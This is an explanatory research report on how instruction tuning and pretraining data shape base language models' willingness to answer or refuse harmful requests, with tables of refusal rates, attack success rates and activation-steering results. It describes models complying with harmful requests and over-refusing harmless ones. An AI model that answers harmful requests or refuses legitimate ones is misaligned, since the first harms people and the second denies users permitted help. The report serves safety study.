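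They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following on three open models. Programs of 151 kilobytes, the size of a photograph, were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. But base models could need programs of megabytes or even gigabytes to reach the best performance. That partly supports critics such as Lambert, who point out that models keep improving with far more tuning than the original hypothesis seemed to allow.

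Other studies suggest why a small change can have a large effect. Lin and colleagues (2024), as discussed by Hewitt and colleagues, found that a base model would already have chosen 77.7 percent of the tokens in a desirable answer. According to the summary in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025), most of the differences were stylistic, such as transitional words, while the knowledge came from the base model. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found a comparable pattern inside seven pairs of base and tuned models. Every base model had an internal direction for analogies, and tuning mainly increased its influence on the output.

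Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could write a story in French and answer questions about code, although both French and code were rare in its tuning data. This suggests that instruction following spreads readily to kinds of requests that a model has seen few examples of.

*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) questioned whether such results meant that earlier models, tuned on standard language tasks, had learned to follow instructions. As An and colleagues describe its results, models trained with misleading task descriptions did about as well on new tasks as models trained with correct ones. This suggests that tuning had taught the models more about what outputs should look like than about what the instructions meant, which fits with the later experiments.

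### Whether answering everything means losing judgment

These experiments show that the form of an answer generalises easily, but the narrow-task models suggest that a model still distinguishes between requests. A model trained on poems wrote verse when a request called for it and answered other requests in prose. In principle, a model could also keep refusing burglary questions while it learned to answer the rest.

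An and colleagues tested something close to this. They took sets of 1,000 answers and mixed in up to 500 refusals from the collection that Bianchi and colleagues had published, but left out the harmful requests that had prompted them. The model saw sentences to the effect that it could not explain how to commit a crime, without ever seeing anyone ask. These are the average refusal rates on four sets of harmful requests, for models trained on LIMA's answers alone:

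| Base model | No refusals added | 500 refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 24% | 72% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 24% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24% | 35% |

Llama and the larger Gemma mostly refused the right requests. Their refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous also rose, but only from 12 to 29 percent for Llama and from 14 to 20 percent for Gemma. No demonstration had shown either model when to refuse. The refusals themselves mentioned crime and violence, and the models must have used what they learned in pretraining to connect those words with the test requests. The smaller Gemma and Mistral were much worse at this.

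At least some models can still recognise a harmful request after training that includes no harmful requests, but they may not refuse it without examples of refusals. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports that shallow changes to a base model are enough to reproduce the safety behaviour of a fully trained one, though not its performance on harder tasks such as mathematics. Refusing may therefore be as easy to bring out as answering, and whether a model refuses or answers could depend heavily on small differences in the training data.

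An and colleagues also tested models tuned in the normal way, on requests with answers and no added refusals. These models refused between 13 and 41 percent of the harmful requests, depending on the base model and the data. All four base models refused least when tuned on Dolly, at 13 to 22 percent. This is only weak evidence that hand-written answers make models more compliant than Alpaca's model-written ones, which may contain traces of GPT-4's caution. People also wrote most of LIMA's answers, and models tuned on LIMA refused more often than those tuned on Dolly in every case.

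The refusal rates may also make weaker models look more cautious than they are. The judge, a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters, had instructions to count a reply as a refusal if it made no attempt to provide what the user wanted, so an irrelevant reply would count as a refusal. It classified 98 percent of 120 test replies correctly, but those were all clear or disguised cases of complying or refusing.

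Neither research team measured how often the same model complied with harmful requests before and after tuning. Hewitt and colleagues measured only helpfulness, although they advised anyone who tunes a model for a narrow purpose to run the same safety tests as for a general chatbot. An and colleagues measured refusals but published no refusal rates for the base models. Some base models already refuse many harmful requests, so the 22 percent that Llama-3.1-8B refused after normal tuning on Dolly could be a steep fall from the base model's rate or even a rise.

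## What harmful text in the pretraining data contributes

A model in the habit of answering requests can help with a harmful one only if it has also learned something relevant to it. Models learn most of what they know from web pages. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) note in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* that more than 80 percent of GPT-3's training tokens came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers usually clean this material before training on it, but some harmful text remains.

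### How much of the web data is harmful

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, classified 3 million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl and from C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned collections that many developers use. GPT-4o used written guidelines to label each page safe, topical or toxic in five categories of harm. A toxic page promotes harm or helps people do it, like a guide to financial fraud. A topical page discusses harm without promoting it, like a news report on a riot or a medical article on addiction.

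They found toxic content in about 4.1 percent of the Common Crawl pages, 2.11 percent of C4 and 3.9 percent of FineWeb:

| Share of pages | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: misinformation and other ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
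| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Toxic in any category | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Topical in any category | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

(The categories add up to more than the totals, presumably because some pages fall into more than one.)

The cleaned collections have much less toxic sexual content than the raw archive, but about as much toxic material on illegal activities. This category, which is mostly hacking and smuggling, is the most relevant to requests for criminal advice. It makes up 0.8 percent of pages, so a collection of a billion pages would contain about eight million such pages.

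These figures are estimates. Two specialists labelled 491 pages by hand as a check. GPT-4o found 79 percent of the pages they considered toxic, and they judged 87 percent of the pages it flagged to be toxic. It did worst on ideological harm, where it found only 57 percent.

The definition of harm makes an even bigger difference. According to Altemir Marinas and colleagues, a 2021 study by Luccioni and Viviano found hate speech on 2 to 6 percent of Common Crawl pages, at least ten times the 0.2 percent in the table. That study relied on keywords, which can't distinguish a page that expresses hatred from one that reports on it.

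The table covers English, and other languages can look very different. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured "pollution" in 11 open Chinese collections. It ranged from 0.5 percent to 83 percent, and in the Chinese part of Common Crawl it reached 79.5 percent in 2026. Most of that was adult content. But the measure counts longer Chinese tokens, not pages, and includes traces of online games and video sites, so much of the pollution is spam that would not help anyone commit a crime.

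### Why keyword filters miss harmful text

The simplest way to clean a collection of web pages is to delete every page that contains a word from a list. This removes a lot of pornography because pornographic pages tend to repeat the same words. But it can miss a page on how to commit fraud, which may read like an ordinary business guide and contain none of the listed words.

Slang and euphemism cause similar trouble. On Chinese websites, "old driver" can mean someone who shares adult material, but a filter that removed every page containing the phrase would also remove pages about elderly motorists. The vocabulary also varies between sources. Zhang and colleagues found that only 13.8 percent of the polluted tokens in mC4, one of the 11 Chinese collections, also appeared in another, CulturaX. A list compiled from CulturaX would therefore miss most of those in mC4. Some of the cleaner collections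 overlapped more. MAPCC and SkyPile each contained more than half of the other's polluted tokens.

Keyword filters also remove text that developers would want to keep. Altemir Marinas and colleagues built a search engine for training data and looked for the phrase "vaccines cause autism" in a version of FineWeb selected for educational value. The top results included an article presenting Japanese data as proof of the claim, a page containing the question and the answer "No", and a report of a court ruling against the claim. A filter that matches only the phrase would either keep all three or delete all three.

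A classifier that reads the flagged documents can correct some of these mistakes. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a word list to find documents related to biological threats. The list flagged 9.36 percent of documents in the part of the training data used last, and a classifier then cleared almost half of them.

Topical pages are worth keeping because they contain much of what a model learns about medicine, history and the news. They probably also help a model recognise harm, since a model that had never read about fraud would have trouble recognising a fraudulent request. They outnumber toxic pages in both cleaned collections, by more than three to one in C4.

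But topical pages can also contain facts that help someone do harm. Mendu and colleagues count ethical hacking tutorials as topical because they are meant for defence, although an attacker could learn from them too. Similarly, advice to householders on how burglars get in can help burglars. The share of toxic pages therefore doesn't measure how much of the data could help someone carry out a harmful request. That amount could be considerably larger, and it would include many ordinary textbooks.

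### Facts, styles and examples of answering

A model can learn facts and procedures from harmful text, such as which chemicals react dangerously or how a particular scam works. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this precise knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents. They contrast it with tendencies such as toxicity or attempting to comply with harmful requests, which don't require such knowledge. They suggest this difference may explain why filtering training data worked better against dangerous knowledge than against toxicity.

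Models can also learn abusive styles of writing, such as slurs, threats and the style of conspiracy theorists' blogs. To test how readily base models continue such text, Mendu and colleagues took 10,376 passages from their web pages, cut each one at a point chosen to provoke a toxic continuation, and had six base models continue it. When the opening was already toxic, GPT-4o labelled the result toxic 76 percent of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because GPT-4o judged the opening and continuation together, so a toxic opening could earn the label by itself. When the opening was safe or topical, the rate was 12 percent. Some of those labels also look doubtful. GPT-4o labelled one continuation toxic for stating that microwave manufacturers were not interested in studying their product's negative effects.

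Finally, a model can learn from examples of people answering harmful questions. If someone on a forum asks how to get past a shop's security tags and another user explains, the thread has the same structure as a demonstration. Training on it makes the model more likely to answer similar questions in the same way. Other users scold or turn away people who ask such questions, and a model can learn to refuse from those replies. Mendu and colleagues did not count these exchanges separately, so we can't tell from their figures whether help or refusal is more common.

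Pretraining may supply some of a model's readiness to answer harmful requests, as well as the knowledge needed to answer them. Instruction tuning then makes answering much more likely than the other continuations the model learned in pretraining.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If instruction tuning mostly brings out what a model learned in pretraining, it should bring out harmful knowledge too. The best-known version of this premise is the superficial alignment hypothesis, described earlier. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) reasoned in *LIMA* that if the hypothesis was true, a small set of good demonstrations should be enough to tune a model.

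"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tests whether language models learn almost all their knowledge in pretraining. The researchers tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 demonstrations. Of these, 400 were questions and answers from Stack Exchange, 200 were wikiHow articles with the title as the request, and 150 were stories from a writing forum on Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 themselves and took the last 50 from an existing set of language tasks.

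Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new requests with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good 65 percent of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, and 43 percent of the time against GPT-4. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca demonstrations.

Thirteen of the 1,000 demonstrations were safety examples, in which the answer partly or fully rejected a toxic or malicious request. Zhou and colleagues also tested the model on 30 potentially sensitive requests and judged 80 percent of its answers safe. Ten of the requests had malicious intent, and the model answered only six of those safely. It did worse when the intent was implicit. Ten requests are far too few to estimate a rate. Still, the tuning was not meant to teach the model how to do harm, so the knowledge behind the four unsafe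 answers probably came from pretraining.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) supported the hypothesis by comparing base and tuned models token by token. The base model would have chosen 77.7 percent of the tokens in a tuned model's answer, the figure cited earlier, and the tuned model's token was among the base model's top three in 92.2 percent of cases. The models differed most near the start of an answer, often over words such as "However" and "cannot". But at every position the base model was given the tuned model's answer up to that point, so the comparison shows that it could continue such an answer, not that it would have started one.

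### Where the hypothesis falls short

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They tuned models on increasing numbers of demonstrations and sorted the remaining mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes levelled off after about 100 demonstrations, while reasoning mistakes kept falling with more.

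They also found that judging models by which answers people or other models prefer can mislead. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's data and another on 1,000 school maths problems. The maths copy solved 46.5 percent of a set of test problems and the LIMA copy solved 14.7 percent, yet GPT-4o preferred the LIMA copy's answers 84.4 percent of the time. An answer can have the style of a good assistant and still be wrong, and LIMA's own results rest largely on preference judgments like these.

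These findings matter for harmful requests because tuning can add to the abilities a model gained in pretraining, as well as making it more willing to use them. A model tuned on thousands of harmless chemistry problems might get better at chemistry overall, including chemistry that could be used to poison someone. The effect is probably small for a general dataset like Dolly.

The contribution of pretraining is easiest to see by comparing a pretrained model with an untrained one. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how long a program a model needs to reach a given level of performance. When they applied their methods to a version of Olmo3 7B with random parameters, their best result on school maths was 1.1 percent, compared with 67.6 percent for the pretrained version. They conclude that pretraining makes strong performance reachable and that later training makes it easy to reach. They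 suggest using the same measure to assess how much easier a released model makes an unsafe task, but they did not test this.

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked inside models to see what fine-tuning does to abilities the models already have. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, they trained small models to count letters in strings and then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some experiments, every fine-tuning string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could get the right answer by counting a, as it had learned to do in pretraining, and adding one.

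When b had been rare in pretraining, the models seem to have made a small, local addition to an existing ability, which the researchers call a wrapper. After gentle fine-tuning, disabling between 5 and 15 neurons restored the ability to count a and damaged the new skill.

They then tried to remove an ability from models that wrote children's stories by fine-tuning them to stop using plot twists. In one version, only 12 percent of the stories still had a twist. After 30 steps of training on stories with twists, the share rose to 56 percent. A comparison model pretrained without such stories also started at 12 percent but reached only 31 percent after the same training. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept much of its ability to write twists.

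These were tiny models with artificial tasks, and larger training steps changed more of the original computation. The story experiment also tested suppressing an ability, whereas instruction tuning brings abilities out. But both experiments suggest that fine-tuning tends to build on what a model learned in pretraining and leave most of it intact, so a few thousand harmless demonstrations are unlikely to erase what it learned from a page about fraud.

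Larger models show something similar for simple facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models true and false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France." They copied activations from the run on a true statement into the run on a false one, one position at a time, and mapped where this affected whether the model judged the statement true. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps for the base model and a version with only instruction tuning were almost identical, correlating at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The tuned models also developed some new representations of facts alongside the old ones. The refusal direction, a direction in a model's activations whose strength tracks whether it refuses, changed considerably more.

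*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found that a base model may contain information that it fails to use. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations could tell true statements from false ones almost perfectly, even when the statements were negated. But several base models judged the negated statements poorly when asked directly, and their post-trained versions did much better.

On another task, however, deciding whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the models' answers worse on average, although classifiers could still separate the texts. In the two models with a saved version from each stage, this change arose during instruction tuning and depended on the early layers. Tuning can thus leave a model's knowledge mostly in place while changing more than the last step of its computation.

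### How readiness and knowledge combine

Suppose someone asks for a convincing fake doctor's note to get a day off work. A model that is willing to answer and has the relevant knowledge writes a short letter with a date, a vague complaint and a recommended period of rest. It doesn't need toxic pages in its pretraining data to do this, because it would have learned what an employer expects from genuine medical letters and articles about sick leave.

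Now suppose the model has the same habit of answering but has never read anything about doctors' notes. It still replies politely and keeps to the subject, but the letter may diagnose a disease that doesn't exist or thank the employer as if they were a customer. Fine-tuning could make such inventions more likely. According to research summarised in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), trying to teach a model new facts at this stage makes it hallucinate more, that is, state falsehoods as if they were true. The small Llama model, whose death threat was in effect signed by a raven, was likewise more willing than able to do what was asked.

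A base model that knows how to write the note but isn't in the habit of answering requests might continue the request with a second employee's complaint about their manager, or with an article on sick pay. It might also write the note, since some web pages contain a request followed by what was asked for. GPT-3 continued the shoplifting question with more questions instead of answering it. Its pretraining data may well have included plenty about shoplifting, but a user who wanted advice would have had to keep trying.

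Some invented numbers show how the two parts interact. Multiplying the share of requests that a model attempts by the share of attempts that would fool an employer gives the share of requests that produce a usable note:

| Model | Attempts the note | Attempts that would work | Usable notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness and knowledge | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Readiness only | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Knowledge only | 10% | 80% | 8% |

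Neither part has much effect without the other. The first two models would get the same score in a study that counted only whether the model tried, even though one produces 16 times as many usable notes.

Whether a model's willingness or its knowledge matters more depends on the request. Writing insults takes little knowledge, and web text contains plenty of examples, so for almost any model trained on it, willingness largely determines whether the user gets what they asked for. Describing a dangerous chemical procedure takes precise knowledge that many models lack, so a willing model may still be of little help.

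*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* compares Llama 2 base models with versions tuned on LIMA's demonstrations, using a standard set of harmful requests, and its results fit this account. Tuning raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average harmfulness score from 3.84 to 4.63, while Meta's fully trained chat version scored 1.00. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 4.34 to 4.61.

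The base models' scores were already high, so tuning cannot account for most of the harmfulness in this test. People with enough skill can get harmful output from a base model without tuning it. Instruction tuning lowers the skill needed, because a plain request is more likely to work.

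## Whether tuning on harmless answers lowers a base model's refusals

Many base models refuse some harmful requests before any tuning, so tuning on harmless demonstrations might make a model more compliant by weakening its existing tendency to refuse. To test this, researchers could send a base model a list of harmful requests and count the refusals. They would then tune the model on demonstrations containing no harmful requests or refusals and repeat the test with the same list, format and counting method.

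The studies described so far all lack some part of that comparison, such as a refusal rate for the base model or demonstrations free of refusals. Only one experiment, from 2026, comes close to the full comparison.

### How often base models refuse

In 2024, a group of interpretability researchers sent 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. The base models refused 48 percent of the requests on average, and the chat versions refused 90 percent. The base models' refusals surprised people who had assumed that models learn to refuse only during fine-tuning. In a follow-up, Pythia 12B, an older open model, refused 13 percent.

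The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a stock refusal phrase. Phrase matching misses some refusals, so the base models' true rate may be higher than 48 percent. The rise to 90 percent in the chat models doesn't show the effect of harmless demonstrations alone, since chat models typically learn from examples of refusals too.

Later tests found a wide range. Du and colleagues measured a rate of 21 percent for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), base models refused 97.5 percent of direct harmful requests for Qwen, 47.5 percent for Llama and 29.5 percent for Ministral. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, tested three base models on two public collections of harmful requests, counting refusals on BeaverTails and harmful answers on HarmBench:

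| Base model | Refusals (BeaverTails) | Harmful answers (HarmBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 35% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 16% | 42% |

Llama refused three times as often as Mistral but also gave slightly more harmful answers. The two columns come from different requests, so they needn't match. A base model can also fail to help without refusing, and one that often rambles will score low on both measures.

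The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of model. When Yu and colleagues tried a third collection, AdvBench, Qwen's rate of harmful answers fell to 7.5 percent, while Llama's was 53 percent. A test on AdvBench alone would make Qwen look far safer than Llama, but the difference was much smaller on HarmBench.

At least some base models can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and respond to them differently, although they do so unreliably. The base version of Llama 3.1 that refused 21 percent of harmful requests refused only 1 percent of harmless ones. Llama 3 refused 0.8 percent of a set of harmless requests chosen because they sound dangerous, and Qwen 2.5 refused 5.2 percent.

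### Incompetent refusals and the wording of the prompt

The base model LLaMA 1 often refused in short, blunt replies, while its chat version, Vicuna, gave long moral explanations. Sometimes LLaMA 1 said that it didn't understand the request or didn't know how to do what the user wanted. The researchers called these replies "incompetent refusals", and found that they became more common when they pushed the model's activations towards refusing.

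Refusals in which the model claims not to know how to do something count the same as any others in a refusal rate, but they may be much easier to train away. People who write demonstrations will rarely make such claims, so training on their answers should make the claims less likely on every subject, including burglary. If most of a base model's refusals are of this kind, harmless demonstrations could plausibly remove many of them without changing how the model responds to the harmfulness of a request.

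How often a base model refuses also depends on the text around the request. The base version of Gemma 2 mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given the standard chat format, so the researchers changed the label on the answering turn to "assistant". Pythia refused 13 percent of requests when the prompt only labelled the turns of a user and an assistant. When the researchers added an introduction describing a helpful and polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were incompetent. The introduction gives the base model a character to continue, and a polite assistant is more likely to refuse than a character such as a criminal's accomplice.

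If researchers test the base model in plain text and the tuned model in a chat format, the change in format could itself raise or lower the refusal rate and distort the comparison. Using the same format for both doesn't fully solve the problem, because the base model may not handle a format that the tuned model was trained on.

Whether a base model refuses also depends on how its reply begins. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first few tokens of replies by the base version of Olmo 3 7B and let the model write the rest. After an apologetic opening, it tended to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike, even one about stopping a Python program. After an opening associated with careful reasoning, it refused more selectively, much as the tuned versions did, and gave harmful answers to only 0.2 percent of unsafe requests.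 That figure rose to 42.4 percent with an opening that differed only in punctuation and spacing.

The overall rate of harmful answers therefore depends on which openings the model prefers:

p(harmful answer) = Σ p(opening) × p(harmful answer | opening)

The sum runs over all possible openings. Suppose, for illustration, that a model uses only those last two openings and chooses the more compliant one 10 percent of the time. It will give harmful answers to about 4 percent of unsafe requests. If tuning raises the more compliant opening's share to 90 percent, the rate of harmful answers rises to about 38 percent, even though the model continues from each opening exactly as before. Harmless demonstrations could have a large effect in this way, and the direction would depend on which openings they make more common.

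### The refusal direction

To find out whether fine-tuning creates refusals or strengthens something already there, researchers have looked at models' activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. For a chosen layer and token position, a common definition is:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The result is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Researchers had already found that in many chat models, how far the activations point along this arrow largely determines whether the model refuses. When they add the arrow to the activations for a harmless request, the model tends to refuse that request too.

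In 2024, the researchers calculated the direction separately for each base model and its chat version. Adding either direction to a base model's activations raised its refusal rate on harmful requests to more than 88 percent. For Gemma and Qwen, further tests suggested that the base and chat versions used the same direction to refuse, and the researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened an existing mechanism in those two models. The evidence for LLaMA 1 was less clear, and its chat training may have changed the mechanism more.

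Du and colleagues seem to contradict this. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the directions from the base and tuned versions had very little in common. They also tried adding the base model's direction to the chat model's activations, the reverse of the transfer from chat to base. These are the shares of harmless requests that each chat model then refused:

| Chat model | With its own direction added | With the base model's direction added |
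|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 68% | 27% |

The 2024 tests had found a shared direction for two of these models. Both results can be right, because the refusal direction seems to transfer well from the chat model to the base model but poorly the other way. The base model therefore already has some way of turning the chat model's signal into a refusal, but chat training must have changed how the model produces or uses that signal.

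The one exception was a version of Llama 3.1 that had been through instruction tuning alone, which refused 85 percent of harmless requests when Du and colleagues added the base direction. They suggested that this version was simply easier to push into refusing.

Other work attributes more of the refusal mechanism to later training. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, compared the base and fully trained versions of OLMo 3 7B. The cosine similarity between their refusal directions, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, was 0.155. Chance would rarely produce a value above 0.07, so the base model had a weak precursor of the later direction. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 checkpoints late in pretraining, so the precursor was not gradually turning into the final direction.

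The same model had learned to distinguish moral from neutral content long before this. A simple classifier trained on its activations separated the two perfectly at every checkpoint from early pretraining onwards. Learning to recognise that a request is wrong is evidently different from learning to decline it, and OLMo learned to decline mostly after pretraining.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found something similar in the smaller OLMo 2 1B. The base version rarely refused, while every later checkpoint refused nearly all of the requests selected for the test. Training on the first word of a refusal changed the activations in a way that partly matched the final refusal direction, as one would expect if much of that direction came from training on examples of refusals.

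Yu and colleagues make the strongest claim that base models contain a refusal mechanism. They searched each model for a small set of components that could produce refusals on its own, and found sets covering less than 1 percent of the model. On new harmful requests, these sets refused every time, and the rest of the model never did. However, the search favoured sets that produced refusals and whose removal made the model comply, so it may have assembled some of this behaviour from general-purpose parts. Repeated searches of one checkpoint also found sets that overlapped by only 26 percent on average. The base models clearly contained what they needed to refuse, but they may not have had a single mechanism for it.

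None of these experiments isolates the effect of harmless demonstrations, because the later versions were also trained on refusals. They do show that the effect could vary between models. A base model that refuses through much the same mechanism as a chatbot may keep refusing after tuning on harmless answers, while a model with only a weak precursor of that mechanism has less refusal behavior to retain.

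### Where the refusals come from

As far as their developers have said, nobody deliberately trained these base models to refuse, and researchers disagree about where the refusals came from.

Base models may refuse harmful requests partly because they learned from chatbot text. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people posted many of its replies online, including refusals, and newer pretraining data probably contains some of them. This would explain why the refusals of base Gemma and Qwen often read like a chatbot's. But LLaMA 1 and Pythia were trained on older text and still refused, so chatbot text can't be the whole explanation. LLaMA 1 refused about half of the harmful requests, close to the average for the three models.

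Developers may also have encouraged refusals through their choice of pretraining data. Qwen 2's data included text written by earlier Qwen models and examples of instructions, and critics suspect that Qwen 1.5 had similar data. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Filtering could raise the refusal rate even if it adds no refusals, because if it removes most of the pages on which someone answers a harmful question, refusals make up a larger share of the replies that remain.

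Some evidence supports an effect of this kind, but it concerns harmful answers, not refusals. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a base model trained on standard data had an attack success rate of 44 percent, compared with 11 percent for one whose data had been treated for safety. In *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues trained a small model on web pages selected for educational value, and its attack success rate was 9.9 percent before any tuning. But a small model may also score low because it rambles, and selecting educational pages changes much more than the amount of harmful advice.

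The remaining explanation is that base models learn to refuse from ordinary people, who often refuse things. Forums are full of replies like "Sorry, I can't help with that, I don't know how." One of the 2024 researchers came to favour this explanation, and it fits LLaMA 1's incompetent refusals well. It doesn't explain as well why base models refuse harmful requests so much more often than harmless ones. To do that, a model would also need to have seen people object to harmful requests in particular, or to have learned what sort of person an assistant is.

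The evidence suggests that more than one of these explanations is right. Older models' refusals show that chatbot text isn't necessary. The chatbot-like wording of newer models' refusals, and the very high refusal rate of a recent Qwen, suggest that newer data adds a good deal. Consistent with this, Wang and colleagues found that after the apologetic opening, Olmo's activations moved closer to those it produced when processing refusals from its own training data.

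That is only a correlation, but the same researchers showed how to get better evidence. In an experiment on maths, they replaced a word that often opened worked solutions in Olmo's training data with "chicken" throughout, then retrained the model. Starting a reply with "Chicken" then raised its score on a set of maths problems from 2.4 to 37.2 percent. Removing chatbot refusals from the data, retraining the model, and counting how often it still refused would do much to settle the dispute.

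### Tuning base models on harmless mathematics

The closest experiment to the missing one appears in a June 2026 paper mainly about helpful-only models. The researchers also tuned several open base models on only harmless mathematics. These models followed instructions on other subjects too, as Hewitt and colleagues had found with school maths problems, but some still often refused harmful requests.

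Training on harmless answers taught those models a general habit of answering, but the habit did not extend to every harmful request, so the simple version of the thesis is wrong for them. The researchers concluded that many base models already lean strongly towards the helpful, honest and harmless character that developers want in an assistant. This fits the earlier idea that harmless demonstrations might select a character who also refuses.

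Another possible reason is that training on maths encourages a way of starting replies that happens to favour refusals. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on mathematics mainly changed the first two tokens of Olmo's replies. On maths problems, it raised the probability of the careful reasoning opening from 0.14 to 0.65, and the base model almost never gave harmful answers after that opening. However, they did not test the maths-trained model on harmful requests, and the 2026 experiment used demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning.

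The result held for only some of the base models, so others may have become largely compliant. A model that often refuses after tuning may also have refused even more often before it, in which case the harmless answers did reduce its refusals. Hand-written collections such as Dolly contain advice, instructions and opinions, which resemble harmful requests much more closely than mathematics does, so training on them might have a greater effect on how a model responds to those requests.

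In the other part of the experiment, the researchers tuned base models to comply with harmful requests. This often caused more misbehaviour on unrelated subjects than the same tuning did in models that already had safety training. Harmful demonstrations therefore easily overturned the base models' tendency to act as a harmless assistant.

### What the base model and the demonstrations each contribute

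Llama 3.1 8B is the model for which the most figures exist, though they come from two studies:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful requests refused | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 21% | Du and colleagues |
| Tuned on Dolly | 22% | An and colleagues |
| Tuned on Tülu 3's demonstrations | 99% | Du and colleagues |
| Meta's finished chat model | 98% | Du and colleagues |

We can't tell from the first two rows whether tuning on hand-written answers lowered refusals or made no difference, because the studies used different requests and counted refusals differently. An and colleagues had a language model judge the replies, while Du and colleagues searched for refusal phrases. If the base rate was closer to the 47.5 percent reported for Llama elsewhere, tuning on Dolly would have cut refusals by more than half.

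The jump to 99 percent is too large for the method to explain. Du and colleagues used the same phrases and the same kind of requests for the base and tuned versions, and this tuned version had been through instruction tuning only. But Li and colleagues note that Tülu 3 includes two collections of safety data. The comparison therefore shows that demonstrations can produce near-universal refusal when some of them teach it, but it doesn't measure the effect of harmless demonstrations alone.

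Mistral 7B v0.3 can comply with very different shares of harmful requests depending on the demonstrations used to tune it. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tuned the base model on about 1,000 Alpaca demonstrations and 256 safety examples. It then complied with between 0 and 8 percent of harmful requests, depending on how they worded the refusals. The official instruction-tuned version complied with about 70 percent. Both versions had the same pretraining, so the difference must come from the training that followed.

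The older Mistral 7B v0.1 allows a rough comparison between a base model and a permissive tuned one. In tests by Yu and colleagues, the base version gave harmful answers to 42 percent of HarmBench requests, and the official instruction-tuned version to 40 percent. That gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because their two measurements of the base version of Llama 3 on the same benchmark also differed by about two points. Tuning made Mistral better at following the instruction format without clearly changing how often it gave harmful answers.

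The base model seems to determine how many refusals tuning can remove, and probably how easily it removes them. Pythia, at 13 percent, refused few requests before tuning. A recent Qwen model refuses many, and some models that tend to refuse still do so after tuning on harmless mathematics. The demonstrations determine whether the model replies coherently, and if they include refusals, they can override almost all of the base model's earlier behavior. If they include none, the refusal rate might fall, stay the same or perhaps rise, and a developer would have to test the particular base model before and after tuning to find out.

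## What a few hundred refusal examples change

A small number of safety examples can make a tuned model refuse most plainly harmful requests. In 2023, Bianchi and colleagues measured how many it takes. They knew of no open collection of safety examples for instruction tuning, so they made one.

### How many safety examples it takes

The researchers began with 2,000 questions from an Anthropic dataset in which hired workers had tried to provoke a chatbot into harmful answers. GPT-3.5 rewrote each question as an instruction, so "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." It also wrote a safe answer to each, usually a refusal, and the researchers reviewed the answers by hand.

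They then tuned three base models, LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B, on 20,000 Alpaca demonstrations. They added 0, 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples to the training data for different versions of each model.

The researchers read the first 50 answers LLaMA 7B gave to a list of malicious instructions, such as a request for ways to make money while breaking the law. When the model had been tuned with no safety examples, they judged 44 of the 50 answers unsafe. Adding 100 safety examples, about 0.5 percent of the data, lowered the average harmfulness of the answers. Adding 500 to 1,000, or 2 to 5 percent, lowered it by a large amount. The other two models followed a similar pattern.

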